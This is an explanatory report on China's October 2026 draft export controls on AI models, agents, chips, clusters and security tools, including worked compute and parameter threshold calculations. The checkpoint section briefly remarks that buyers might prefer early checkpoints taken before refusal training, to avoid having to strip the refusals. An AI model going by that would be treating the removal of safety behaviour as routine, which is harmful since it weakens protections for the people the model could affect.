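# China's October 2026 draft export controls on 23 AI technologies

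## What the catalogue is and what was proposed in October 2026

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export is a government list of know-how that cannot be exported, or can be exported only under licence. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology have kept it since 2001. On 16 October 2026 the two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the list, 23 of them in artificial intelligence. The AI items include large language models, software agents, chip design, computing clusters and cybersecurity tools.

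The draft came out as Announcement No. 48 of 2026. 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, reproduces the notice. Annex 1 contains the list, the thresholds and the policy notes. The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version had appeared as of early December 2026. The only part of the announcement that already binds exporters is a duty to register certain transfers of the listed technologies before they happen.

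### Prohibited, restricted and free

The catalogue is based on two pieces of legislation. The first is the Foreign Trade Law, which dates from 1994 and which the legislature last amended on 27 December 2025, according to a listing document on HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange. Article 20 empowers MOFCOM, working with other departments, to draw up, adjust and publish the list, according to a ministry spokesperson in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text on the state news portal 中国网. The second is the Regulations on Technology Import and Export, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2001 and which set out what an exporter has to do.

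Together the two sort every technology into one of three classes. Prohibited technologies may not leave China, restricted technologies need an export licence, and all others can be exported freely. The ministry repeated the licence requirement when it last revised the list, as China Daily's *New catalogue of technologies prohibited and restricted from export published* (2025) reports. Under the Regulations, a contract to export a restricted technology takes effect only on the day the authorities issue the licence.

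Unlisted technology can be exported freely, but the exporter still has to register the contract with the commerce authorities. The contract is valid once the parties lawfully conclude it, even if it has not been registered. This contract registration is permanent and separate from the temporary registration that began on 16 October 2026. The ministry told Xinhua that most AI technology would stay in the free class after the revision (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

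The published principles do little to explain why a technology is banned rather than restricted. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them in its *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. They allow a ban to protect national security, the public interest, public morality, health or the environment, or to comply with other Chinese laws or with treaties. The grounds for a restriction are almost identically worded. An exporter therefore cannot infer a technology's class from how dangerous it is and has to look up its entry in the catalogue.

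Each entry has a number, a name and usually several control points, which define the technology that the entry covers. The number ends in J for a prohibited item (from *jinzhi*, to prohibit) or X for a restricted one (from *xianzhi*, to restrict). Entry 083201X, for instance, has the broad title of non-ferrous metals metallurgy, but exporters need a licence only for the technologies in its control points. One of these points used to cover a single "dissolution method" for recovering gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, from the liquid left over in alumina production. In July 2025 the ministries rewrote that point to cover extraction by methods such as ion exchange, which brought a different set of companies under control without changing the entry's number or title.

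### Technology, products and the dual-use list

The catalogue covers technology, meaning the knowledge of how to make or do something. The spokesperson said it does not cover products made with a listed technology. A manufacturer could export goods made with a restricted process but would need a licence to send the process to a foreign partner.

The draft applies this principle unevenly. For solar power, Announcement No. 48 extends control to key equipment that embodies a listed technology, presumably because a buyer of the production line also gets much of the process. Software also blurs the line between product and technology, because a copy of a trained AI model is both what a customer might want to buy and the technology the ministries want to control. The spokesperson's test is whether a restricted technology moves out of China. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explainer from a commentary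 account linked to China's state broadcaster, observes that people outside the industry easily confuse exporting technology with exporting products. Much of the alarm over a Chinese "AI ban" rested on that confusion.

Dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, fall under a separate system based on the Export Control Law of 2020 and dedicated regulations. Under those rules, MOFCOM and the customs administration issued the current licensing list, 商务部's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. As its title indicates, this list covers technologies as well as physical items, so a company whose technology is missing from the catalogue still has to check the dual-use lists. CSET counts the catalogue and two dual-use lists as the three major documents of Chinese export control.

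### AI in the catalogue before 2026

The catalogue's treatment of AI first became a subject of public debate in 2020. On 14 August President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. On 28 August the two ministries amended the catalogue. The law firm Crowell's *Recent Changes in Chinese Export Controls* (2020) describes the amendment, which newly restricted AI speech interfaces, including speech recognition, and personalised content recommendation based on data analysis, among other technologies.

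The second of these described TikTok's central asset, the system that picks the next video for each user. ByteDance could still negotiate with American buyers, but it now needed a licence from Beijing to hand over the algorithm. This gave the government a say over the part of the business that buyers wanted most, without forbidding the sale. Restricting an item can give the government this influence even if it never refuses a licence.

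The next revision shortened the catalogue instead. The ministries proposed it in December 2022, and the final version of December 2023 removed 34 entries and added four, taking the total from 164 to 134. Personalised recommendation stayed on the list.

In July 2025 the ministries added an entry on materials for battery cathodes and five control points on lithium extraction, made the change on gallium, and deleted three entries on traditional Chinese architecture and building environmental control. CSET reads the battery additions as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies. None of the changes concerned AI.

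### The October 2026 proposal

The new draft covers 40 technologies and would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, gives the same totals and lists 23 technologies in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The solar technologies are for making polysilicon, wafers and cells, and the biomedical ones concern cell and gene therapy, small nucleic acid drugs and disease-causing microorganisms.

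The 23 AI technologies fall into four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The addition is large compared with earlier revisions. The catalogue held about 130 entries after July 2025, so if each of the 40 technologies became a separate entry, the list would grow by nearly a third and be longer than before the 2023 cuts. The ministry presents the revision as routine maintenance and as a guard against misuse.

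The ministries asked for comments on the draft's range of technologies, technical indicators, control policies and simplified procedures, any of which could change before a final version. Some early coverage mistook the draft for a rule already in effect. Chan (2026), for example, reported on the list under the headline *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*.

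Work on the draft began in the first half of 2026, according to 玉渊谭天. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions said that the control points of some AI entries kept shifting over several months to keep up with the industry. The ministry says that it consulted research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies before publication, and that it will take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. That promise matters more for AI than for metallurgy, because a threshold that covers only the largest models of 2026 could cover ordinary ones two years later unless someone raises it.

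### The technical terms

The AI entries depend on a few terms from machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program learns from examples.

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. The model turns the text into numbers and puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The simplest unit might take two inputs, *x* and *y*, and compute *ax + by + c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has an enormous number of parameters, and its size is usually measured by counting them.

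Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training starts from random values. The model predicts the next token in a passage, the training program compares the prediction with the token that really follows, and it then adjusts every parameter slightly so as to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens the numbers have settled into values that produce useful text. The finished set of numbers is the model's weights. (In practice "parameters" and "weights" refer to the same numbers, the first word mostly when people count them and the second when they copy or publish them.)

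*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article by 荣 (2026) in the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, puts the Chinese models Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 at more than two trillion parameters each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Training such a model requires a data centre, but its weights can be copied onto a drive or sent over a fast connection, and whoever holds a copy can run and adapt the model on their own hardware without asking the developer. DeepSeek has posted the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro for anyone to download, while Baidu keeps those of ERNIE 5.0 to itself.

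Source code is the text that programmers write. For an AI model, it includes the programs that prepare the data, run the training and operate the finished model. A foreign company that had a Chinese model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could use the model as it stands with some fairly standard software. From the training code, the company would learn how the developer built the model and could try to build another, though it would still need the data and the computing power.

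Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal fractions. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or six followed by 24 zeros.

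A larger model does not always need more compute to train. Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The formula then counts only the active parameters. A model with two trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active at a time, would need about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 10 trillion tokens. That is half as many as the first model would need, although this model is twenty times as large. The draft sets separate thresholds for parameters and compute, so a developer has to work out both.

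An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. If asked why a company's website is slow, a chatbot will suggest some likely causes, while an agent can break the job into steps, open the server's logs, run a speed test, use the result to decide what to check next, and perhaps change a setting and test again. An agent is usually built around a language model that can call on tools, which are other programs such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. Further software keeps track of the plan, passes instructions to the tools and feeds the results back to the model. Several agents may share a larger job. The draft lists large models and agents as separate groups, so a company that wants to export a complete agent would have to check the model against one set of entries and the agent technology against another.

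## The 23 entries and which of them would be banned outright

The draft would ban the export of at least three kinds of AI technology. One is any large model trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law, and offered as a service. The others are high-performance agents made wholly or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and AI that writes and disguises malicious software. Companies could still export chip designs, cluster technology and even the largest language models with a licence.

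### The entries

The announcement on the ministry's website, 商务部 (2026), describes the AI technologies only by group and lists the individual entries in Annex 1, a separate file. The table below lists 15 technologies that the ministry or news reports have identified. Most come from 荣's magazine article, which covers models, agents, chips and clusters. In Xinhua's report, a ministry spokesperson named the items on malicious code and vulnerability discovery, and Global Times added voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by their voices.

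| Technology | Group | Proposed class |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on core data and then offered as a service | Large models | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on important data and then offered as a service | Large models | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models above a size, compute or ranking threshold | Large models | Restricted |
| High-performance agents made wholly or mainly for highly sensitive uses | Agents | Prohibited |
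| Agent technology that reaches set performance figures (266505X) | Agents | Restricted |
| Design of AI processor chips | Computing clusters | Restricted |
| Design of flash memory chips | Computing clusters | Restricted |
| Design of working-memory chips | Computing clusters | Restricted |
| High-speed links between chips or machines in a large cluster | Computing clusters | Restricted |
| Keeping a training run going when parts of a cluster fail | Computing clusters | Restricted |
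| Scheduling of communication within a cluster | Computing clusters | Restricted |
| Clusters that combine different kinds of chip | Computing clusters | Restricted |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Information processing | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Information processing | Restricted |
| Voiceprint recognition | Information processing | Restricted |

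The table's rows may not match the annex's entries one for one. An entry can have several control points, so the four cluster technologies might be separate entries or parts of one, as might the two restricted kinds of large model. The grouping is also partly inferred. The ministries have no separate group for chips, but 玉渊谭天 treats chip design and cluster links together as AI's physical infrastructure, so the ministries probably count chips under computing clusters. Global Times also lists "AI information processing technologies" among the restricted items, which could be an entry or the group's name. Anyone whose technology is missing from the table still needs to check the annex.

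The ministry gives the split between bans and licences only for the whole draft, which would ban 14 technologies and require licences for 26. At least three of the bans fall outside AI, according to the spokesperson's answers in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), an article on a financial news site. They cover technology for disease-causing microorganisms, proprietary process platforms for cell and gene therapy, and the production of solar modules from perovskite, a newer material than silicon. With three AI bans already in the table, the AI total is between three and 11, so between 12 and 20 AI technologies would need a licence. 荣 reports one ban on models, one on agents and none on chips or clusters, so any AI ban beyond the three in the table would most likely be in information processing.

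### How to read an entry

Entry 266505X, on agent technology, is a good example because its control points are unusually detailed. Its X ending marks it as restricted, where a J would mark a ban. The middle pair of digits appears to follow China's standard industrial classification, in which 65 is software and information technology services. (The 32 in 083201X, the metallurgy entry, is likewise the number for non-ferrous smelting.)

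荣 describes the control points in two sets. The first set covers planning a long task, coordinating many agents, and choosing and using outside tools. Each ability has its own minimum figures, and technology that reaches them for any one ability needs a licence. The second set covers fast decisions in a changing environment, such as a real-time strategy game. Technology in this set needs a licence only if it meets every condition.

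Whether a system is covered can depend on whether it must meet "any" or "all" of the conditions in a set. A company whose agent works reliably with hundreds of outside tools but cannot cooperate with other agents would need a licence because of the agent's tool use alone. A system that beats nearly every human player at a strategy game but takes a full second to react would fall outside the second set, because it fails the condition on speed.

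The exporter has to do this testing. For the registration already in force, the ministry expects companies to judge for themselves whether their technology falls within the listed scope. The spokesperson also said that "most" of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators. For the rest, the company has only the wording of the entry to go on, as with the ban on models trained on core data.

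### Models trained on core data

As worded in 华尔街见闻, this ban covers only large models that a developer both trains on China's core data and uses to provide a service. Short accounts tend to omit the service condition, including AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026), published on the day of the announcement. Read literally, the entry would not cover a model that a research institute trained on core data and kept for its own experiments, although other secrecy and data rules might well stop that model from leaving China.

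The term "core data" comes from Article 21 of the 2021 Data Security Law, which sets up a system for grading data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm that would result if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it. Core data is the top grade and covers anything that bears on national security, the lifelines of the national economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. The law requires stricter management of core data but does not list which data qualifies.

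Important data is the next level down. The law does not define the term, and it leaves ministries and regions to draw up catalogues of important data for their own fields. Later State Council rules, in force since January 2025, define it as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the running of the economy, social stability or public health and safety if it were leaked or tampered with. The rules for the car industry, for example, count traffic flows around military zones and the operating data of electric car charging networks as important data.

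Under the draft, a large model trained on core data and then offered as a service is a prohibited item. The wording for restricted items is the same except that "important data" replaces "core data", and developers of these models can apply for a licence. A 2024 national standard treats core data as the most sensitive part of important data, so a model trained on core data would fit both descriptions. The ban would presumably prevail, since developers could otherwise avoid it by getting a licence for a restricted item.

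A model's training data matters because training leaves traces of it in the weights, so exporting the weights could export some of the data. Language models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, and a user who asks the right questions may extract facts that the developer never meant to release. China already lets companies send important data abroad after they pass a government security assessment. The draft would treat a model trained on such data in much the same way, but would require a licence instead of the assessment.

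It is much less clear how much protected data brings a model under the entry. The published wording sets no minimum share, so on a strict reading a single protected document would be enough, even for a model trained on trillions of tokens. Developers also often train a finished model further on a smaller set of specialised data. If a hospital group or grid operator did this with records that the original developer never saw, the adapted model would seem to fall under the entry, while the original would not.

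Developers also build new models from the outputs of old ones. A model built this way may learn some of the protected data's content without being trained on that data directly. It is unclear whether the phrase "trained on" covers this case.

It would also be hard to prove what a model was trained on, because nobody can reliably identify all of its training data from its weights. A company would have to rely on its records, which are often poor for text collected from the web. Since March 2024, China's data-transfer rules have not required companies to submit data for assessment as important data before sending it abroad, unless the authorities have told them it is important or have published it as such. If the ministries took the same approach to models, most commercial developers could rule themselves out fairly quickly. The spokesperson's answers do not address this possibility.

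In the draft, "core" and "important" describe the data. A company's flagship model is therefore not prohibited just because it is central to the company or the country, but an obscure model built for one government office could be. The terms have already caused some confusion, with an industry researcher telling Global Times that "core large models" would be prohibited and "important large models" restricted.

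In theory, a model under this ban could still have foreign users. The ministry says that giving foreigners access to a model through a hosted service does not count as exporting it, but that statement refers to restricted models. It does not address prohibited ones, even though this ban covers only models offered as a service. The spokesperson's broader test is whether technology leaves China, and a model running on servers in China would not. A cautious company would still want this confirmed in the final version.

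### Agents for highly sensitive uses

Agents are banned if they meet two conditions. They must be wholly or mainly for use in national critical information infrastructure, defence and the military industry, core government affairs or similar settings. They must also perform at a high level, which 荣 explains as reaching the control indicators in the restricted entry, 266505X.

The exporter therefore checks the 266505X figures first. An agent that falls short of them comes under neither entry, even if a defence ministry uses it, though the dual-use lists might still cover it. If the agent reaches the figures, the exporter needs at least a licence and has to ask what the agent is for. 玉渊谭天 describes this as an upgrade, in which a sensitive use turns a restricted technology into a prohibited one.

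Chinese law already defines critical information infrastructure. State Council regulations from 2021 apply the term to important networks and systems in fields such as energy, transport, water, finance, communications and online government services, where a breakdown or data leak could seriously endanger national security or the public interest. The authorities for each field decide which systems qualify and notify the operators, so a software company can ask a power grid operator whether its control system qualifies. The company has no comparable way to find out what "core" government affairs are, and the words "or similar settings" could cover uses that the entry does not name.

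"Mainly" will be harder to apply than "wholly". Suppose a company in Shenzhen sells an agent that diagnoses faults in computer networks. It has 200 customers, most of them retailers and hotels, but a state grid company pays for half of the development and uses a version with extra functions. By number of customers, the agent is mainly a commercial product. By revenue, its status is less clear, and the grid version on its own would probably fall under the ban. Such a company has good reason to keep the code and records for the two versions separate from the start, so that it can still apply for a licence to export the commercial one.

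The entry is also ambiguous about whose infrastructure and defence it means. "National" critical infrastructure most naturally means China's own. In that case, the ban protects knowledge of how sensitive Chinese systems work, since an agent designed for them would contain some of it. But the references to defence and government affairs could also cover an agent built for a foreign army or ministry, in which case the ban would keep Chinese technology out of other countries' sensitive systems. 玉渊谭天's summary, that control depends on where a technology is used and whom it serves, fits either reading. A Chinese company bidding to automate a port or power station abroad would need to know which reading the ministries intend.

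### AI-driven malicious code

The third confirmed ban covers AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, which is software that steals data, damages a system or gives an attacker control of it. Antivirus programs detect much of this software by its signature, a stretch of code recognised from earlier attacks. Mutation rewrites the code so that it does the same harm but no longer matches the signature. Attackers have used simple versions of this technique since the early 1990s, mostly by encrypting or shuffling parts of a program. A language model can rewrite the whole program as many times as the attacker likes.

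The ministry explains this ban more fully than the other two. The spokesperson told Xinhua that the technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems or to get around national security defences. The spokesperson also warned of harm to China and humanity if non-state groups or malicious actors obtained it. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which finds weaknesses in software, would need only a licence. The ministry does not explain why the two are treated differently, but companies can repair the weaknesses they find, while malicious code has few uses other than attack.

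Malicious code has some legitimate uses. Security firms write it to test their customers' defences, and an antivirus company might generate thousands of variants to train its own detector. The entry's name does not exempt such work, so a Chinese security firm could give a foreign subsidiary its variant generator only if the control points contained an exception.

The entry probably covers systems built or adapted to write malicious software, such as a model trained further on samples of malicious code or a program that runs a model's output through antivirus software until a version goes undetected. It is unlikely to cover general-purpose models just because they can write some malicious software. Any model that writes good software can do that, so the ban would then cover every strong coding model in China, but the draft has a separate licensing route for large models and the ministry says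 that most AI technology will remain free to export.

The spokesperson's answers in 华尔街见闻 first call the technology "AI-driven" and later "autonomously" AI-driven. The second version would be narrower, because it could leave out tools that a person directs at each step. Which meaning applies depends on the wording of Annex 1, and a company with a borderline tool could have asked the ministries to clarify it during the comment period.

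### What the bans depend on

Size, computing power and ranking affect whether a model needs a licence, but none of the three bans depends on them. A model with seven billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, would be prohibited if its developer had trained it on core data and offered it as a service. A model with three trillion parameters, trained only on public text, would need a licence at most. 玉渊谭天 also says that the controls based on data apply to models of any size. The entry says "large model", so it probably excludes a simple program that sorts images, but no published figure marks the lower limit.

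Performance is a partial exception, because the ban on sensitive uses applies only to agents that reach the 266505X figures. But performance alone never leads to a ban. A hotel-booking agent would remain a restricted item however far it exceeded the figures.

The AI entries do not suggest that the ministries simply ban whatever China does best, since the leading models and the most advanced chip designs are all in the restricted class. The solar entries fit that explanation better. Global Times reports that Chinese companies lead the world in perovskite cells, and the draft would ban the export of that technology. Heterojunction cells, an advanced silicon design with uses in space, would need only a licence. The ministry justifies the solar controls by the technology's growing use in aerospace and defence. If that were the whole reason, one would expect the design with space applications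 to face the stricter rule.

The bans apply to every destination. 玉渊谭天 contrasts the Chinese draft with the American AI diffusion framework of January 2025, which would have set different rules for different countries before Washington dropped it that May. China's ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025, and offers automatic licences in several situations. But prohibited items cannot be licensed for any buyer.

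CSET describes the prohibited part of the catalogue as technologies that may not leave China under any circumstances. The draft is less strict in biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of proprietary process platforms for cell and gene therapy, but according to the spokesperson, the controls would not apply when a company licenses its platform to a foreign partner or uses it for contract research and manufacturing. A drug company could therefore keep most of its foreign business despite the ban. The spokesperson offered no similar exception for the prohibited AI items.

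The only exclusion that applies to the prohibited items is for technology already in the public domain. The Ministry of Commerce applies it to the whole AI field, without distinguishing prohibited items from restricted ones. If an academic journal has already published a university team's method for mutating malicious code, the controls don't cover that method, though they do cover unpublished improvements to it.

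## When a large language model's weights and source code would be restricted

A Chinese developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large language model if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. These tests are in entry 266504X of Annex 1, which Token Runner's explainer *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes item by item. 荣 gives the same three tests, and *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news site Caixin (财新网), leads with the parameter figure.

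A model trained on important data and offered as a service would need a licence whatever its size. The published wording of the other three tests has no service condition, so they would also apply to a model that its developer has never offered to anyone.

荣 checks four leading Chinese models against the entry. Three meet its size test and one meets its rank test. Based on the available figures, probably none meets the compute test, although American and European rules rely on compute more than on any other measure.

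### What the entry covers

Reports on the annex say that "core technology" includes the weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture, and know-how for optimising training and inference. (Inference means running a finished model.)

A training run can last for months, so the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to avoid losing all the work if hardware fails. A late checkpoint performs almost as well as the finished model, and a buyer with enough hardware can continue training from it. If the entry covered only the final weights, a company could export the checkpoint saved just before them. Some buyers may prefer an early checkpoint to the finished model because, near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a buyer of an earlier copy would not have to remove those refusals.

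The architecture is the model's design, including how many layers of calculation it has and how it selects which groups of parameters to use for each token. Chinese developers often describe their architectures in technical papers, and published designs would fall outside the controls. The restriction would therefore mostly affect companies that don't publish their designs.

Know-how for inference is worth a good deal commercially. DeepSeek charges one yuan per million tokens that its V4 Flash model reads and two yuan per million it writes, according to *国产大模型改写全球AI调用版图* (崔, 2026), an article from the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily. 钟新龙, a researcher the newspaper interviewed, credits several techniques for combining low prices with strong performance, including the mixture-of-experts design and sparse attention, in which the model looks back at selected parts of a long text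 instead of all of it. A foreign company that had the weights of such a model without the engineering around it could still run the model, but each answer might cost far more.

Source code is harder to classify than weights because companies reuse it. The same code may have trained both a model with two trillion parameters and one with 30 billion. Only the larger model meets a test for restriction, but the code is part of the technology of both. The safest reading is that the code needs a licence, since a buyer could use it to train another very large model. A company that wants to send a small model abroad with its training code would then have to remove any code it developed for the large one or apply for a licence.

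### Counting parameters

The size test is the easiest of the three to apply, because a developer knows how many parameters its model has and an official with a copy of the weights could check the number in minutes. 玉渊谭天 argues that numerical thresholds save companies from guessing what regulators want and let officials concentrate on the transfers that carry real risk. The parameter count comes closer to doing this than either of the other tests.

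The published wording refers to the number of parameters without mentioning active ones, and 荣 applies it to each model's total. The total is also the more plausible reading, because there would be little reason for a size test that counted only active parameters. It would hardly ever cover a model that the compute test had missed. A model that used two trillion parameters for every token would reach 10²⁶ operations after only 8.3 trillion tokens, and large models now train on much more text than that. DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

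Even a model's total parameter count can be uncertain, because it depends on which parts are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in its main model and another 14 billion in a module that predicts tokens further ahead. The module is useful in training, but the model can run without it. If a main model had 1.97 trillion parameters, the exporter would need a licence only if a module of the same relative size were counted.

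A developer could also redesign a model to stay below the parameter threshold. Removing 6% of the parameters from a model with 2.1 trillion would leave about 1.97 trillion. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer could remove the groups of parameters that the model uses least, perhaps with only a small loss of quality. Storing each parameter less precisely, a common way to shrink the file, would not change the parameter count.

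### Estimating training compute

Suppose that a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active at a time, on 40 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This model meets the size test with about an eighth of the compute that the compute test requires. The table shows how much a developer would have to scale up to reach 10²⁶.

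| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 12% |
| 50 billion | 333 trillion | 10²⁶ | 100% |
| 417 billion | 40 trillion | 10²⁶ | 100% |
| 2 trillion | 8.3 trillion | 10²⁶ | 100% |

The formula covers only the main training run, which developers now follow with a good deal of reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six more. If the model in the example generated and trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would use another 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its total would rise to 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold.

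For a model closer to the threshold, the developer would need to know which operations count. The published test gives only a number, which leaves open whether developers must include later fine-tuning, failed training runs, or the compute used to generate synthetic training text. The last could be large. A small model trained on the answers of a much bigger one benefits from all the compute that went into the bigger model, even though its own training run may use little.

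A developer can also calculate the number of training operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and by the useful operations each performed per second. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to a business newspaper's report on model use (宋, 2026, *23.45万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续十周领跑，包揽榜单前六*). If each chip performed 200 trillion useful operations per second, which is an illustrative figure and not Meituan's, the cluster would perform 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ in about 116 days.

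A Chinese company could meet the compute test with domestic chips if it devoted a cluster of that size to one model for four months. Officials can also use the hardware method to check a developer's estimate, since understating training tokens may be easier than hiding months of electricity bills and chip logs.

### How four leading models score

The ministry has not named any model that the entry would cover, as Token Runner points out. The assessments below rely on 荣's article, the formula, and what the developers have published about these models or their predecessors.

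| Model | Total parameters | Size test | Compute test | Ranking test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion | Met | Probably not met | Depends on the date |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion | Met | Probably not met | Depends on the date |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 2.4 trillion | Met | Probably not met | Depends on the date |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Not met | Probably not met | Met, according to 荣 |

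When Baidu introduced ERNIE 5.0 in November 2025, it said the model had 2.4 trillion parameters and that fewer than 3% of them (at most 72 billion) were active at a time. The model's size alone brings it under the entry. Training a model of this kind on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and reaching the compute threshold would take about 230 trillion tokens.

According to DeepSeek's published description, V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which works out at about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations before any later training. The model is a fifth below the size threshold and a factor of ten below the compute threshold. The entry covers it only because of its ranking, and since DeepSeek has already released the weights publicly, 荣 concludes that the draft would not restrict it in practice.

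Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max already meet the size test, so the result is the same whether or not they also meet the compute test of 10²⁶ operations. They could meet it, and their predecessors give some idea of what that would take. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 in 2025 with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K3 would need more than 30 times as much. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for Qwen3.8-Max, the newer model would have to use about 460 billion parameters for each token, far more than Chinese developers usually activate.

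荣 expects the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to fall outside the controls for the same reason as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to send its weights abroad. In practice, the controls would therefore mainly affect ERNIE 5.0 and any unpublished versions of the other three models.

Some developers evidently think they have technology within the draft's scope. MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. This does not show which test those models meet, or even that MiniMax was certain they met one, since a company has much less to lose by registering than by failing to register when it should have.

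### The top-ten test

The third test in the annex is whether a model's capability has reached a "globally leading" level. According to Token Runner, a note in the annex defines this as ranking in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Of the three tests, this is the only one that measures what a model can do and the hardest to apply.

The published definition does not name a leaderboard. Some leaderboards rank models by people's choices between two anonymous answers, some by average scores across a set of examinations, and others by a single skill such as programming. A model may therefore be sixth at programming and thirtieth in general conversation. If a place on any mainstream leaderboard is enough, the test could cover dozens of models. If a model has to be in the top ten on most leaderboards, the test might cover fewer than ten, with fewer still from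 China.

Leaderboards also differ in what they count as a model. Many rank versions of the same model separately, such as a fast version and a slower one that does more reasoning. If three American companies each had four versions of one model ranked above the best Chinese model, the Chinese model would be thirteenth on the list rather than fourth, and would not need a licence.

The rankings that Chinese newspapers reported most eagerly in 2026 measure popularity, not ability. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, publishes the number of tokens each model handles in a week. In the ranking that 崔 reported on 10 August, Chinese models held the top five places, with DeepSeek's cheap V4 Flash first and its flagship V4 Pro fourth. 钟 attributes part of Flash's success to the retirement of older versions, which moved their users onto the new one.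 Such an increase is not evidence of a model's capability, and a token count is not an evaluation in any normal sense.

宋 reports both a usage ranking and a test score for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu. In early July it ranked fifth by use on OpenRouter. It scored 51 points on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, the highest of any open model. An exporter that used the OpenRouter ranking would be applying a different test from the one in the annex.

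OpenRouter's figures show how fast a ranking can change. V4 Flash was first in early July, but 第一财经's *中国产品包揽全球大模型调用量前五* (2026), published on 2 August, put Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 first and Tencent's Hunyuan 3 third, after Hunyuan 3's weekly use had grown more than tenfold. V4 Flash was first again in 崔's report eight days later. 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek一款大模型单周调用量，登顶全球第一* that a DeepSeek model also led in late October. Capability rankings are probably steadier, because a finished model's test scores don't change from week to week, but a model still falls in the ranking whenever somebody releases a better one.

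Whether a company needs a licence can therefore depend on what "at the time of export" means. Suppose a company signs a contract in March to supply a model's weights to a hospital chain in Brazil. The model is ninth on the relevant list in March and thirteenth when the company sends the weights in June. If "export" means the transfer, the company doesn't need a licence. If it means signing the contract, the company did need one, and under the existing Regulations the contract has not yet taken effect.

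A model can also rise in rank, although less often. A leaderboard may add tests that suit it, or the developer may improve it between signing and delivery. Contracts that promise regular updates are especially awkward because each new version could have its own rank on the day it is sent. The easiest solution would be for the ministries to name the leaderboards and fix a date, such as the day the company applies. The ranking test needs clearer operating guidance more than the other tests do, and the two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told 玉渊谭天 that companies now mostly want such guidance.

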